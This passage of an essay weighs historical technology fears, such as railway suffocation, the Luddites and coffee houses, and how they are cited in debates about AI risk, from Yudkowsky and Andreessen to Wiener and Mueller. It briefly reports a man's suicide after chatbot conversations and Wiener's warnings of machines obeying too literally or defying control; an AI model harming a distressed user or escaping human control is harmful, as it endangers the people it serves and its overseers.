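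The headlines of 31 October 1938 are good evidence that newspaper editors wanted to discredit radio, but they tell us little about what listeners felt. That fits Anslow's theme of established businesses attacking newcomers, but the established business in this case was the newspapers, which is awkward for a collection of newspaper clippings.

### Did people think train passengers would suffocate?

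A popular story about early railways is hard to trace to anyone. The National Railway Museum writes in Google Arts & Culture's *5 Facts You Didn't Know About the Railway* that some doctors warned in the 1830s that speeds over 30 miles an hour could crush the lungs, but it does not name them. Another version is a quotation usually attributed to Dionysius Lardner, the first professor of natural philosophy at University College London: high-speed rail travel is impossible because passengers, "unable to breathe, would die of asphyxia".

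Hooniverse's *Thursday Trivia* says there is no record that Lardner held this opinion. Hooniverse is a car blog and not much of an authority, but people who repeat the quotation can be careless. For example, Legends of America's *Railroad Quips, Quotes & Jokes* describes Lardner, who was born in Ireland in 1793, as an American journalist and short-story writer who lived from 1842 to 1914. That description fits Ambrose Bierce, whom the list also quotes.

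Lardner did worry about railways. *Early British Railway Tunnels* (Pragnell 2016) quotes an 1836 essay in which he described riding behind a steam engine through Glenfield Tunnel, about a mile long, on a line from Leicester. He found the annoyance "very great" even in a closed carriage, and he wanted ventilation shafts no more than 200 yards apart. But he also reported that about 400 passengers a day used a shorter tunnel at Leeds, generally without objecting. On another occasion he argued that a train whose brakes failed in the Box Tunnel would reach 120 miles an hour and break up. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the line's engineer, replied that Lardner had left friction and air resistance out of the calculation. Lardner could be badly wrong about trains, but the suffocation remark does not seem to be one of his mistakes.

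Deutinger (2012), in *Über „fortschaffende Mechanik“ und „eiserne Kunststraßen“*, calls a German version of the story a legend that persists in history books. In it, a Bavarian medical board warned in about 1835 that steam travel would cause "delirium furiosum", a kind of wild frenzy. Gizmodo has repeated this as a real study. The archive of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences, where Deutinger works, holds the opinions that Academy members gave when the engineer Joseph von Baader sought a railway patent in 1815. One reviewer guessed that railways would suit only certain districts. Another, Julius Konrad von Yelin, attacked Baader's mechanical design and the cost. Nobody in Deutinger's account raised passengers' health, but Baader's railway used horses, so this is weaker evidence about fears of steam travel than it looks.

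Some of the documents are fake. In a much-copied letter dated January 1829, Martin Van Buren, as governor of New York, supposedly warns "President Jackson" about trains that travel at 15 miles an hour, but Andrew Jackson did not take office until March. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Martin Van Buren and the Railroads* judges the letter bogus for this and other reasons, but adds that other people at the time did express such views.

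Victorians were already collecting stories about fears of new transport for fun. In a passage reproduced on The Victorian Web, the novelist Charles Reade mocked earlier objections that railways would be bad for morals, bad for highwaymen and deadly to partridges. *Railway Adventures and Anecdotes* tells how someone seriously advised Lord Campbell to rest for a day at York on his first coach journey to London, because the speed of eight miles an hour had supposedly killed several passengers by apoplexy. Either the story is older than the railways or someone later changed it from trains to coaches.

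The closest thing to a medical source is also retrospective. Felton (2021), in *People Once Believed That Women's Uteruses Would Fly Out On Speeding Trains*, quotes a *Lancet* article, written some years after the event, which recalls the claim that 20 miles an hour was "fraught with danger to the respiration". The breathing story is therefore probably not pure invention. An anthropologist had made the claim in Felton's headline to the *Wall Street Journal*, but Felton could find no source for the speed the anthropologist gave. Felton did find a physician's warning that a railway journey just before menstruation could displace the uterus, which is wrong but less dramatic.

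The documented warnings from doctors in the 1830s were about tunnels. In 1836 medical witnesses told a House of Lords committee on the proposed Brighton railway that damp, stagnant air full of fumes would make passengers ill, and one said he would not let his patients travel on any line with a tunnel. Some opponents had a financial interest in a rival route. Nicholas Cundy was promoting a line to Brighton without tunnels, and John Herapath, who edited the *Railway Magazine* and condemned tunnels in it, was the assistant engineer for Cundy's route.

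People's actions are often better evidence than what newspapers printed. The National Archives' *What was rail travel like in 1830?* introduces an account by a man who rode the Liverpool and Manchester Railway two weeks after it opened. Samuel Smiles, George Stephenson's biographer, claimed that five million people used the line in its first eight years and that two died. Pragnell notes that Smiles was not neutral, but people certainly did ride the trains. Scientific American's *Wear of the System by Railway Traveling* reports that a Dr. Smith took a spirometer, which measures the volume of breath, onto English trains. He found that travellers breathed in about 150 cubic inches more air a minute than usual in first class, and about 250 more on the engine.

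The Victorians did worry about trains. Harrington writes in *The Neuroses of the Railway* that railways inspired "deep anxieties" from the beginning. The evidence supports the claims that many people were uneasy about speed and that some doctors feared the air in tunnels, but not the claim that people in general expected to suffocate at 30 miles an hour.

### Did it fail to happen, or did people stop minding?

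The first podcast episode called old fears about the phone, the bicycle and the novel foolish, and said of all three, "We love them". Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019), a reply to the podcast, quotes the passage and objects that critics have sometimes correctly predicted a technology's effects. *The Doomers Were Right*, an October 2025 post by the blogger algon33, goes further, arguing that several fears often cited as silly, about television, coffee shops, textile machines and books, all came true.

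Rulers feared that people who met in coffee houses to read the news and argue would turn against them. Charles II of England ordered the coffee houses closed in December 1675 but backed down within two weeks. Scott Alexander points out on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that coffee-house organizing contributed to the Glorious Revolution of 1688 and to the French Revolution. On 12 July 1789, two days before the Bastille fell, Camille Desmoulins called a Paris crowd to arms outside the Café de Foy.

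The evidence shows at most that coffee houses contributed to the two revolutions. William of Orange brought an army to England in 1688, and in 1789 the French state was close to bankruptcy and bread was short. Without coffee houses, the plotters might have met in taverns. Still, Charles was right to think that opposition would gather in coffee houses. Many people now approve of what followed, but he would have called it a catastrophe.

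The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. Quillette describes them as skilled artisans who feared that industry would replace a high-status craft with factory drudgery, and concludes that they were right. They were largely right about their own trades. The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, lost their work to the shearing frame, and hand-loom weaving declined as power looms spread. But the Luddites' name is now also associated with a much broader fear, that machines will leave workers as a whole without jobs. That did not happen in nineteenth-century Britain, where total employment grew.

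According to Quillette, such critics "erred not in their predictions" but in thinking that the effects were incompatible with a good society. That seems wrong about the Luddites. A cropper who lost his livelihood at fifty was harmed by that loss, not by mistaken values, and those who gained from cheap cloth were mostly other people, many of them not yet born. Their approval does not make his prediction a false alarm.

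Quillette's explanation suits cars better. Twentieth-century moralists feared that the car would make dating and casual sex easier, and the essay says they were right about this as well. It offers no evidence, and the claim is hard to test. A couple with a car could certainly get away from their parents, but cinemas and dance halls also took courtship out of the family parlour, and contraception surely had more effect on whether couples had sex. The moralists were probably right about the direction of the change, though nobody can say how much of it was due to the car. The remaining disagreement is about values, since a father in 1925 who thought unchaperoned courtship wicked could agree on all the facts with a couple today who met on a date.

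Several of algon33's other examples are weaker. The essay claims that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, but it gives no figures, and plenty of people still read such works. Religious critics warned that the game Dungeons & Dragons would lead players to consort with devils. This warning came true, according to algon33, because audiences now accept a devil or an orc as a hero, but the critics meant actual devils. The prediction that easier divorce would bring more divorce came true, but it was not difficult to make, and the divorce rate in the United States has fallen since about 1980. The example of books and memory is sounder. In Plato's account, Socrates thought that writing would weaken people's memories, and few educated people can now recite an epic poem.

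The essay concedes that the doomers were "not wholly correct" and that books, looms and coffee shops did not bring all the dangers people warned of. The author thinks the benefits were worth it. Quillette grants that conservative critics have often been "comically wrong".

algon33 observes that people said coffee shops would destroy society when they might have made the more modest claim that coffee shops would breed rebels. Only the modest claim came true, so a collector on either side can make the fear look right or wrong by choosing which claim to quote. The same is true of the Luddites, where the collector can quote the cropper's fear for his trade or the fear of general unemployment.

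### Did people prevent the harm by acting on the warning?

A danger can also disappear because somebody dealt with it. Early railway companies locked passengers into their carriages. Pragnell quotes a complaint in Parliament that the practice was "pregnant with danger to vast numbers", which may sound overcautious to a modern reader. On 8 May 1842, the leading engine of a train from Versailles to Paris broke an axle in a cutting at Meudon. The carriages piled into the wreck and caught fire with the passengers locked inside. Estimates of the death toll range from 52 to 200.

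The French then stopped locking passengers in. Nobody now worries about burning to death behind a locked carriage door, and a cropped, dated clipping of the parliamentary complaint would look much like the warnings about bicycle face. But the complaint was justified, because Meudon had shown what could happen when a railway locked its passengers in. No one can say how many lives the unlocked doors saved, because the crash also led engineers to study metal fatigue, the gradual cracking that can break an axle, and better axles would have prevented some later disasters whether or not the doors were locked.

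Tunnel air is harder to judge. A group of doctors and a lecturer in chemistry examined the air in a tunnel and found it dry, clear and free from smell. They concluded that a "properly constructed" tunnel was no more dangerous than open track. The witnesses of 1836 may have been wrong, or ventilation may have solved the problem they complained of. Watford Tunnel had six shafts, and the shafts in Kilsby Tunnel cleared the smoke within minutes. Engineers needed many such shafts for digging anyway, so the doctors can't take all the credit. Lardner's unpleasant trip through Glenfield, which had eight shafts but only a single narrow bore, suggests that the nuisance was real, though far less serious than the scarlet fever and smallpox that one witness had mentioned.

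The best check is to look for places or periods in which people ignored the warning. Nobody limited trains to 30 miles an hour to protect passengers' lungs. Trains went far faster than that, so caution can't be the reason nobody suffocated. Women likewise kept cycling despite Shadwell's warning, and it didn't damage their faces. Penny-farthing riders, by contrast, stopped flying over the handlebars because manufacturers changed the machine.

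### What counts as a false alarm?

A claim should count as a false alarm only if a real person made it in earnest, in a dated text that others can check. The Van Buren letter and *Punch* both fail this test. One sincere person is enough to make a warning, but showing that "people" or experts believed it takes broader evidence, such as a survey, a count of articles, a law or a record of what people did.

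The claim should also be kept as strong as its author made it, and anyone counting failed fears should fix the wording before looking up the outcome. The harm must then not have occurred as the author described it. If it did occur and later generations approved of it, the author predicted correctly but held values that went out of fashion. The harm must also have been absent even where people took no precautions against it.

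The fear of bicycle face meets these conditions, although it was probably never a mass belief. The fear of suffocation at speed was false, so it easily meets the conditions about outcome, but it may not meet the one about authorship. Until somebody finds more people who believed it, we can infer little from it about people's judgement in the 1830s. The croppers' fear for their trade came true, and the complaint about locked carriages was a sound warning that belatedly led to a remedy.

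Many of the fears in the clippings can't be shown to have been right or wrong. For example, nobody measured whether the Walkman made its owners lonelier, and nobody can test whether the French Revolution would have happened without cafés. It would be a mistake to count such fears as false alarms merely because no one has proved the harm, and equally mistaken to count them as warnings that came true.

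## How is this history used in debates about AI?

People drew lessons from old technology fears long before chatbots existed. In 1955 President Eisenhower dismissed worries about automation by saying that the same fears had "plagued people for 150 years and always proved groundless". The Pessimists Archive quotes him in a history of automation fears, and the same sentence could appear in a newspaper column about AI today.

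Since early 2023, writers have used this kind of history against at least four fears about AI: that it will wipe out humanity, put people out of work, stop pupils from learning, or produce fakes too convincing to detect. Most of the best-known examples concern extinction, and several rely more on failed prophecies of doom than on past fears about bicycles or novels.

### Yudkowsky and *The Population Bomb*

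In late March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, wrote in *Time* that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI was that everyone on Earth would die. Within the week, Pessimists Archive replied with *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), which compares him with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968). The world's population has grown from 3.5 billion to more than eight billion since Ehrlich wrote, but the famines he predicted did not happen, largely because farmers learned to grow far more food. The author concludes that "history will prove Yudkowsky just as wrong as Ehrlich".

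Part of the comparison is about character. The author considers both Ehrlich and Yudkowsky fatalists with too much invested in their predictions to question them. At 90, Ehrlich still thought he had got only the dates wrong. The author asks for the latest date by which Yudkowsky would admit that doom was not coming, which is a fair question for anyone who predicts a catastrophe. Yudkowsky had given one rough indication when he said that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Those children will start kindergarten in about 2028, so nobody could have checked this prediction in 2023, and "a fair chance" is too vague to score even then.

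The author also disputes Yudkowsky's account of the technology. Yudkowsky had likened people fighting a hostile AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top program. The author replies that chess, unlike the real world, is a bounded game that a computer can practise against itself millions of times. The author also suggests that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns and that nobody is close to building such a system. One reader answered that the simplicity of chess explains why computers mastered it decades ago, but does not show that messier tasks are beyond them. The reader's argument seems stronger, and the claim that nobody is close to building such a system is much harder to defend in late 2026 than it was in 2023. None of these arguments depends on the example of Ehrlich.

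The most serious part of the article is about governments acting on false alarms. Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and many others had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of powerful AI systems. The author thinks a delay would kill people by holding back lifesaving drugs discovered with AI, and points out that fear of overpopulation led to forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China. Those policies did enormous harm, but it is less clear how much of it was due to Ehrlich, since India had started a national family planning programme in 1952, sixteen years before his book.

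Ehrlich's forecast probably counts as a false alarm in the strict sense. Plant breeders such as Norman Borlaug prevented a great deal of hunger, but they had begun in the 1940s, so Ehrlich's warning did not save people. The forecast is a better example than bicycle face because many educated people believed it, and its deadlines have passed.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the same history. It notes that the *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964 and that an age of obesity followed, and it calls AI "the latest in a series of panics", all of which it says were wrong. But panics are disproportionate by definition, so the fact that past panics were wrong leaves open whether the alarm about AI is a panic.

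### The tech panic cycle

In May 2023 the Center for Data Innovation in Washington published *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, in which Grady and Castro describe a four-stage "Tech Panic Cycle". At first only inventors and enthusiasts know about a new tool, and fears stay low until "doomsayers" discover it. Panic then rises as journalists chase readers, politicians repeat the fears and industries that stand to lose join in. The fears subside once the public starts using the tool. Finally, the critics move on to the next invention.

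Grady and Castro thought generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request, had reached the second stage but not yet the peak. They advised policymakers to hold off on any new rules aimed at it until the hysteria passed. Italy's data protection authority had banned ChatGPT that March, and European lawmakers were drafting amendments on generative AI for the EU's AI Act.

The model resembles Orben's Sisyphean cycle, but Orben wants scientists to collect data earlier so that they have answers in time, while Grady and Castro want lawmakers to wait. Their cycle has no stage in which a feared harm occurs, so someone living through the second stage can't use it to tell whether the alarm is a panic or a sound warning.

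They illustrate the cycle with printed books, recorded sound and films, and some of their clippings would fit in the Pessimists Archive. In 1927, for example, a physician at Heidelberg blamed tooth decay on the jazz age. But the history of recorded sound is less reassuring than they suggest. They write that musicians' fears for their jobs were "clearly unfounded" by 1942, since recordings had not replaced live shows. Yet within a few years of the arrival of sound films in 1927, thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films in cinemas were out of work.

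The musicians' complaints also led to remedies. Grady and Castro themselves report that the American musicians' union banned its members from recording in 1942 and later agreed to wind down the ban in return for royalties. The composer John Philip Sousa had earlier objected that companies were reproducing composers' work without paying for it. Grady and Castro accept that his complaint was legitimate, and in 1909 Congress gave composers a royalty on recordings. This history is therefore an odd case to cite in favour of holding off new rules.

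They do say that "the point is not that all concerns are invalid", and accept that past risks were sometimes real and that society and markets adapted to them. They count deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people, among the actual risks of AI. They call fears of imminent mass unemployment "hyperbolic". As evidence, they offer a useful correction to a *Vice* headline, which doesn't depend on history. The headline said that GPT would affect the jobs of 80 percent of American workers, but the research had estimated that about 80 percent might see at least a tenth of their tasks affected.

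Grady and Castro rely more on the comparison with the past when they discuss suicide, but it is a poor argument there. The *Brussels Times* had reported that a man killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. Grady and Castro object that the story dangerously implies a causal link, and say that it repeats nineteenth-century claims about novels. They are right that one death can't establish a cause. But the resemblance is no reason to dismiss the fear about chatbots. The German television series suggests that the old claims about novels were partly right, and a chatbot, unlike a novel, can reply to a suicidal person.

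### Andreessen, LeCun and Ng

The most widely read use of the archive is Marc Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World", published on 6 June 2023. Andreessen is a venture capitalist who helped write an early web browser. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words against the "hysterical fear and paranoia" about AI.

He discusses history in only a few sentences, which bakingpixel's *a16z* (2023) reproduces. He says that every important new technology has set off a moral panic, and gives electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet as examples. He credits the Pessimists Archive with documenting these panics and says their history makes the pattern "vividly clear". He adds that the present panic is not the first about AI.

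He concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, so the mere existence of a moral panic doesn't mean there is nothing to be concerned about. But he complains, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, that a panic inflates "what may be a legitimate concern" until people find it harder to deal with serious problems.

This claim is weaker than the one people often take from the archive. Andreessen argues that panic makes people judge badly, and someone who believes AI is very dangerous could agree. He therefore needs other arguments to show that the danger is small. On extinction, for instance, he argues that AI is not alive and has no goals, so fearing that it will decide to kill people is a category error. Cars, which are on his list of past panics, illustrate his concession well, since road crashes now kill more than a million people a year.

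Fortune pointed out that Andreessen had money at stake, because AI is core to many of the start-ups he invests in. He also had a political aim. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) reports that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington". The essay brought the archive new readers, including a guest essayist in South Africa's Daily Maverick, who enjoyed the old articles about typewriters, radio and air travel and went on to worry that a "froth of moral panic about AI" would lead to questionable policy.

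At the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. He mainly argued that people will design AI systems to be safe and controllable, much as they learned to make reliable jet engines. He made the historical argument more fully in March 2024 on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he recommended the Pessimists Archive. One of his examples was the fear that train passengers would be unable to breathe above 50 kilometres an hour, though this story is hard to trace to anyone who believed it.

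Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's Brain research team and now invests in AI start-ups, praised the archive in November 2023. That autumn he also argued that some large technology companies encouraged talk of extinction because heavy regulation would hurt their open-source competitors.

Grady and Castro made a similar charge against a different target. They called alarmism "a lucrative business" and noted that Yudkowsky's nonprofit had received nearly $15 million from the funder Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020. Their own centre belongs to a foundation that takes money from technology companies. The financial interests on every side are a good reason to check a speaker's examples, but they do not settle whether the argument is sound.

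### Norbert Wiener and "this time it is different"

Warnings about a technology are harder to ridicule when they come from experts in it. Arthur Shadwell, who warned women about "bicycle face", was a physician and did not build bicycles, but some warnings about AI come from people in the field. Innovation Origins, a Dutch technology news site, put AI at the end of a "List of evil technologies". The entry includes Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI scientist who left Google so that he could speak about the technology's dangers, and a survey in which 36 percent of AI experts worried that advances could lead to a disaster.

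In 2023 the Pessimists Archive published an essay about Norbert Wiener, an earlier expert who had said similar things. Wiener was a mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The essay treats "cybernetics" as his name for AI, which is a little loose, though his work did influence AI research.

In 1949, a year after Wiener's book *Cybernetics* appeared, an editor at the *New York Times* asked him to describe what the ultimate machine age would be like. The editor rejected his first two drafts, then asked for a copy of the first so that the two could be combined. Wiener declined because it would have taken too much coordination. The second draft survives and contains several distinct warnings.

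Wiener predicted that machines, like the genies of old fables, would do what people asked for, which might not be what they ought to have asked for. A factory could bankrupt its owner by following orders too exactly, and an automatic weapons system could win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. He also warned that factories with almost no employees could bring an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". He ended by saying that people could be humble and live well with the help of machines, or "be arrogant and die".

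Ten years later, in late 1959, Wiener went further in a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which he published the following year. He began with Samuel Butler, the English writer who had predicted in the 1860s that machines would evolve past people and rule them. Wiener admitted that this had not happened, but said that machines had since become far more advanced and that Butler's catastrophe was coming nearer. People want a slave to be both clever and obedient, which he thought was impossible: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." The press took him seriously and presented him as a better-educated Butler.

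Arthur Samuel of IBM replied that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, he said, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in". His reply has some force against the idea that machines will want to rule. It has much less against the worry that they will obey too literally, because that problem comes from what people put in. Samuel's own draughts program also fits his claim poorly, since he gave it the rules and a way of learning, and it learned to play better than he did.

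The essay sympathizes with Samuel. It casts Wiener as a "conscientious Goliath" facing a "Corporate David", and says that today LeCun and others who dispute warnings about AI get called corporate stooges while the press takes wild predictions seriously. It ends by saying that neither Wiener's prophecies nor Butler's came true, "but this time - like last time - it is different". The line is ironic, because Wiener had said that Butler was wrong in his day but that things had changed, and people who warn about AI now say the same about Wiener.

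The joke is good, and it fairly points out that Wiener got at least the timing wrong despite his expertise. But "this time is different" can be true even after being false twice, and whether Wiener's warnings were wrong or only early depends on the warning. One reader commented that Wiener's generation had underestimated how hard it would be to build such machines, and that people are now much closer to doing it.

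### Jobs

The archive has more material on jobs than on extinction, and draws a more modest conclusion from it. Its series "Redundant" covers a century of fears that machines would put people out of work. In 1921 the *New York Times* ran a book review headlined "Will Machines Devour Man?". In 1931 Einstein blamed the distress of the Depression on machines. In 1940 President Roosevelt warned Congress about surplus labour, and Karl Compton, the president of MIT, publicly disagreed with him. One of Kennedy's labour secretaries spoke of workers on a "slag heap". In 1995 Jeremy Rifkin published *The End of Work*.

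The series also quotes the reassurances. Henry Ford wrote that machines created a hundred jobs for every one they eliminated, and gave his own company as an example. The management writer Peter Drucker said that automation destroyed jobs in some plants and industries but created more overall. Ford had a business interest in saying so, but he and Drucker were right that employment would keep growing.

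John Maynard Keynes was optimistic about the long run, but a reader who saw only the archive's quotation from him would think he was an alarmist. The archive quotes his remark that the world was suffering from "a new disease", technological unemployment. In the same essay, Keynes called this a temporary phase of maladjustment and predicted that his grandchildren's generation would be far richer.

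The Pessimists Archive says the debate is about how fast technology will take jobs and how many it will create, and it does not conclude that AI will take no jobs. It adds that people can picture a lost job more easily than one nobody has invented yet. This seems right, but it leaves open what will happen with AI. One reader replied that AI automates thinking itself, so people are now in the position horses were in when cars arrived.

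Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive, was similarly careful when he discussed Andreessen's essay in July 2023. He thought worries about AI's long-term effect on jobs "may well be in a class by themselves", but he expected the shift to be about as large as the earlier movements of workers out of farming and, more recently, manufacturing. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because those movements were very hard on some of the workers.

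The City AM column *Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they've always been* is much bolder. Its author told an MIT professor, who believes that AI will kill jobs, that people who fear new technology overlook how far societies and markets adapt. The professor objected that nobody can prove it will always turn out well. Perhaps not, the author replied, but so far mass adoption of technology "always has turned out well for humanity". The column adds that big changes usually take longer than most people expect, which is probably its strongest point, because slow change gives people time to retrain. However, technology can benefit humanity as a whole and still harm particular groups, as it did the croppers of Yorkshire.

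In February 2026 Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, drew on sellers' past promises about technology rather than past fears of it. Cappelli (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction*, recalls that the 1964 World's Fair in New York showed robots that were soon supposed to do everyone's housework. The exhibits moved to Disney World and ran for thirty years with the same promise, but the robots never arrived. This example supports doubting forecasts of how soon machines will be able to do a job, but it is weak evidence about what will happen to workers once machines can do it.

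### Schools and fake pictures

Chatbots in schools are usually compared to calculators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made this comparison in an interview in January 2023, about two months after his company released ChatGPT. He said schools had adapted to calculators and changed what they tested, and that they would have to adapt to generated text as well. He added that this was a more extreme version of the same thing.

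The research on calculators gives that argument some support, though less for children of nine or ten. The right way to use the comparison is to test chatbots the same way. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did so with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems, but on a later exam without it they did 17 percent worse than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely removed the harm. This is one experiment in one subject, but its result is clearly worse than the average for calculators.

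The Strategy Unit's *We've Been Here Before* (2026), a blog post from an analysis team in England's health service, makes a gentler comparison that goes back to Socrates's worry about writing. It calls AI the latest addition to a very long story that also includes the printing press, the telegraph and the word processor. The post aims only to offer some perspective, and it grants that Socrates was "not entirely wrong", since people do rely on written records instead of memory. This use of the history is hard to object to because it involves no claim that anyone's worry is false.

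In an article for Freethink, Anslow describes a 1912 attempt to ban fake photographs in America, and suggests that the government's mistakes then could help people decide how to regulate images and videos altered by AI. He assumes that manipulated images are a problem worth regulating. This is one of the better uses of an old newspaper story, because he considers what people tried and how it went, not only how worried they sounded.

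### What does Anslow think about AI?

Anslow is more favourable to AI than Andreessen's concession might suggest, but he does not dismiss every risk. In the conversation with Tracinski, he discussed what he calls the "Black Mirror fallacy", after the television series about technology going wrong, and described it as a kind of "science folklore". His interview with McBride covered a related "Frankenstein fallacy". He seems to use both terms for the mistake of treating frightening stories as evidence about real machines. That is a reasonable complaint about some AI commentary, though Wiener used the story of the genie to illustrate a problem he had worked out on other grounds.

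McBride introduced the interview by saying that the panic over AI is nothing new, and that the Walkman, coffee and chess had set off similar waves of fear. Anslow offered a framework called the "Three P's", which McBride says "predicts every tech panic in history", and explained why he thinks elites in English-speaking countries are the most pessimistic about AI. Such a framework would be useful to people who deal with the press, but to be useful for judging AI, it would also have to distinguish panics from warnings that were right.

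They also discussed how coffee caused a moral panic and then helped bring about the Enlightenment. If coffee did have that effect, the fear of it came true, but later generations were glad of the result. The comparison with AI therefore suggests that AI may also change society a great deal, as many people who worry about it already think.

The interview's title refers to "the only AI fear to take seriously". McBride's written introduction doesn't name this fear, which is left for the recording, but it lists a discussion of how to predict real technological risks more accurately. So Anslow accepts that at least one fear about AI is worth taking seriously despite the archive's examples of past fears. He must identify it by something other than whether people feared earlier inventions, since they feared nearly all of them.

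In a second interview with McBride, he described "seven deadly cynics", groups that he says hold back every new technology and now threaten the future of AI. He also discussed why "fear-mongers never pay for being wrong". This is partly right, since Ehrlich remained famous. But people who wrongly say that a product is safe often escape consequences too, and a fair rule would apply to both groups.

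### Cosmic alarmism

Three commentators attacked AI alarm within five days of each other in September 2026. The first, Huddleston, worked for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Charles Koch, whose institute later helped pay for Feifer's podcast, co-founded Cato. In *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, Huddleston (2026) argues that people have found solutions that balance the risks of technology "without shutting down innovation". On this view, the old dangers could be real, and people dealt with them, which is close to what happened with locked railway carriages. The view suggests looking for an equivalent remedy for AI.

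George Pitcher, a British commentator, was harsher three days later. *AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026) calls the alarm a mixture of "eschatological hysteria and Luddism" (eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the end of the world). Pitcher also suspects the industry of spreading the scare to attract investment. Whenever AI drops out of the news, he writes, somebody from an AI company announces that it will kill everyone. Andreessen's critics, by contrast, suspect him of playing down the danger to protect his investments. Either suspicion could be true of particular people, but that wouldn't show how dangerous AI is.

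John Mueller, a political scientist who has argued for decades that Americans exaggerate threats to their security, published the most developed of the three pieces on 18 September. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) lists failed predictions about war rather than fears about bicycles and novels. After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilization. After the Second, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of everything we call life was close. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, said that the world was moving towards a nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. According to Mueller, alarmists then turned to Japan, China and terrorism, and AI is the threat they have left.

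This is a better comparison for extinction fears than the Walkman is, because Morgenthau and the others predicted catastrophes on a roughly similar scale, and some of them were serious scholars. It still has two problems. The next war did come, and it killed tens of millions of people, so the prime minister exaggerated a real danger. Mueller also approves of a *New York Times* editorial's claim that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If restraint is part of the reason there was no nuclear war, then fear of one may have helped to prevent it, and Morgenthau's mistake was to think that nothing could be done.

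Mueller also criticizes how people now state their fears. Some put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at 10 percent. If everyone is still alive in ten years, he says, they will be able to claim that they were 90 percent right. Events can hardly prove a single forecast of this kind wrong. But a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be worth worrying about even though it probably won't happen, and critics can ask the forecasters for their reasons now.

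In November 2026 Cato returned to the subject with *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary by the journalist Rikki Schlott. Schlott (2026) acknowledges that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and even think, and recommends history as a guide. The full headline includes the claim that technology "Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". The clippings mainly document people's fears, so figures on health and income would be better evidence for this claim about technology's effects. Those figures would show a very large improvement over two centuries, partly because people noticed that some machines were dangerous and fixed them.

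## What is the argument from past fears to AI?

People who cite old technology fears against warnings about AI rarely write out their argument, so they use the same clippings to support very different conclusions. Some conclude only that today's warnings might be mistaken, while others conclude that nobody needs to listen to them. The argument has at least four versions, and evidence that is sufficient for a weak version may be far from sufficient for a stronger one.

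### Humility

1. Some people who gave confident warnings about past technologies were wrong.
2. People who warn about AI can make the same kinds of mistake.
3. Therefore, their warnings could be wrong.

This argument requires very little to be true. Ehrlich's failed prediction of famines is enough to support the first premise, and the second is only that people who worry about AI can be wrong, which most of them would accept. The argument is a reason not to be certain of disaster, but the chance of disaster could still be large.

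It also applies to people who give reassurance. According to Quillette, no model forecasting American house prices just before the 2008 financial crisis allowed for a collapse, because one had never happened. That is slightly overstated, since prices fell heavily in the early 1930s, but forecasters did trust a run of good decades too much.

Humility doesn't answer any specific reason for concern. If an engineer explains why a bridge may fall down, someone still has to check the explanation, even though engineers have been wrong before.

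### Discounting

1. People raise alarms about almost any new technology, whether or not it is dangerous.
2. If people would have raised an alarm either way, the alarm is weak evidence of danger.
3. People have raised an alarm about AI.
4. Therefore, that alarm, by itself, is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

This is close to what Andreessen argued in his more careful passages. Work on why people become alarmed gives the first premise its best support. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, listed several causes of pessimism about the internet: older people distrust what the young use, bad news sells, companies stir up fears about their rivals, and many people believe that media harm others more than themselves. Each of these could produce alarm about a harmless invention.

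Suppose a burglar alarm goes off in an empty house, and a neighbour explains that it goes off whenever a lorry passes. The explanation removes the alarm as a reason to think there is a burglar inside, but it doesn't show that there isn't one, as searching the house and finding nobody would. Your level of worry should return to what it was before the alarm rang, which might still be fairly high for a house in a rough area.

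Philosophers call these two kinds of information rebutting and undercutting defeaters. McGrath explains the distinction, which John Pollock drew, in *Undercutting Defeat*. A rebutting defeater, like the search of the house, is a reason to think that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater, like the passing lorry, is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. Discounting is undercutting, because it removes one reason to worry about AI but gives no reason to feel safe. People who cite old alarms as reassurance often miss this difference. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* attacks AI alarm, but it correctly says that the label "technopanic" does not mean the technologies are harmless.

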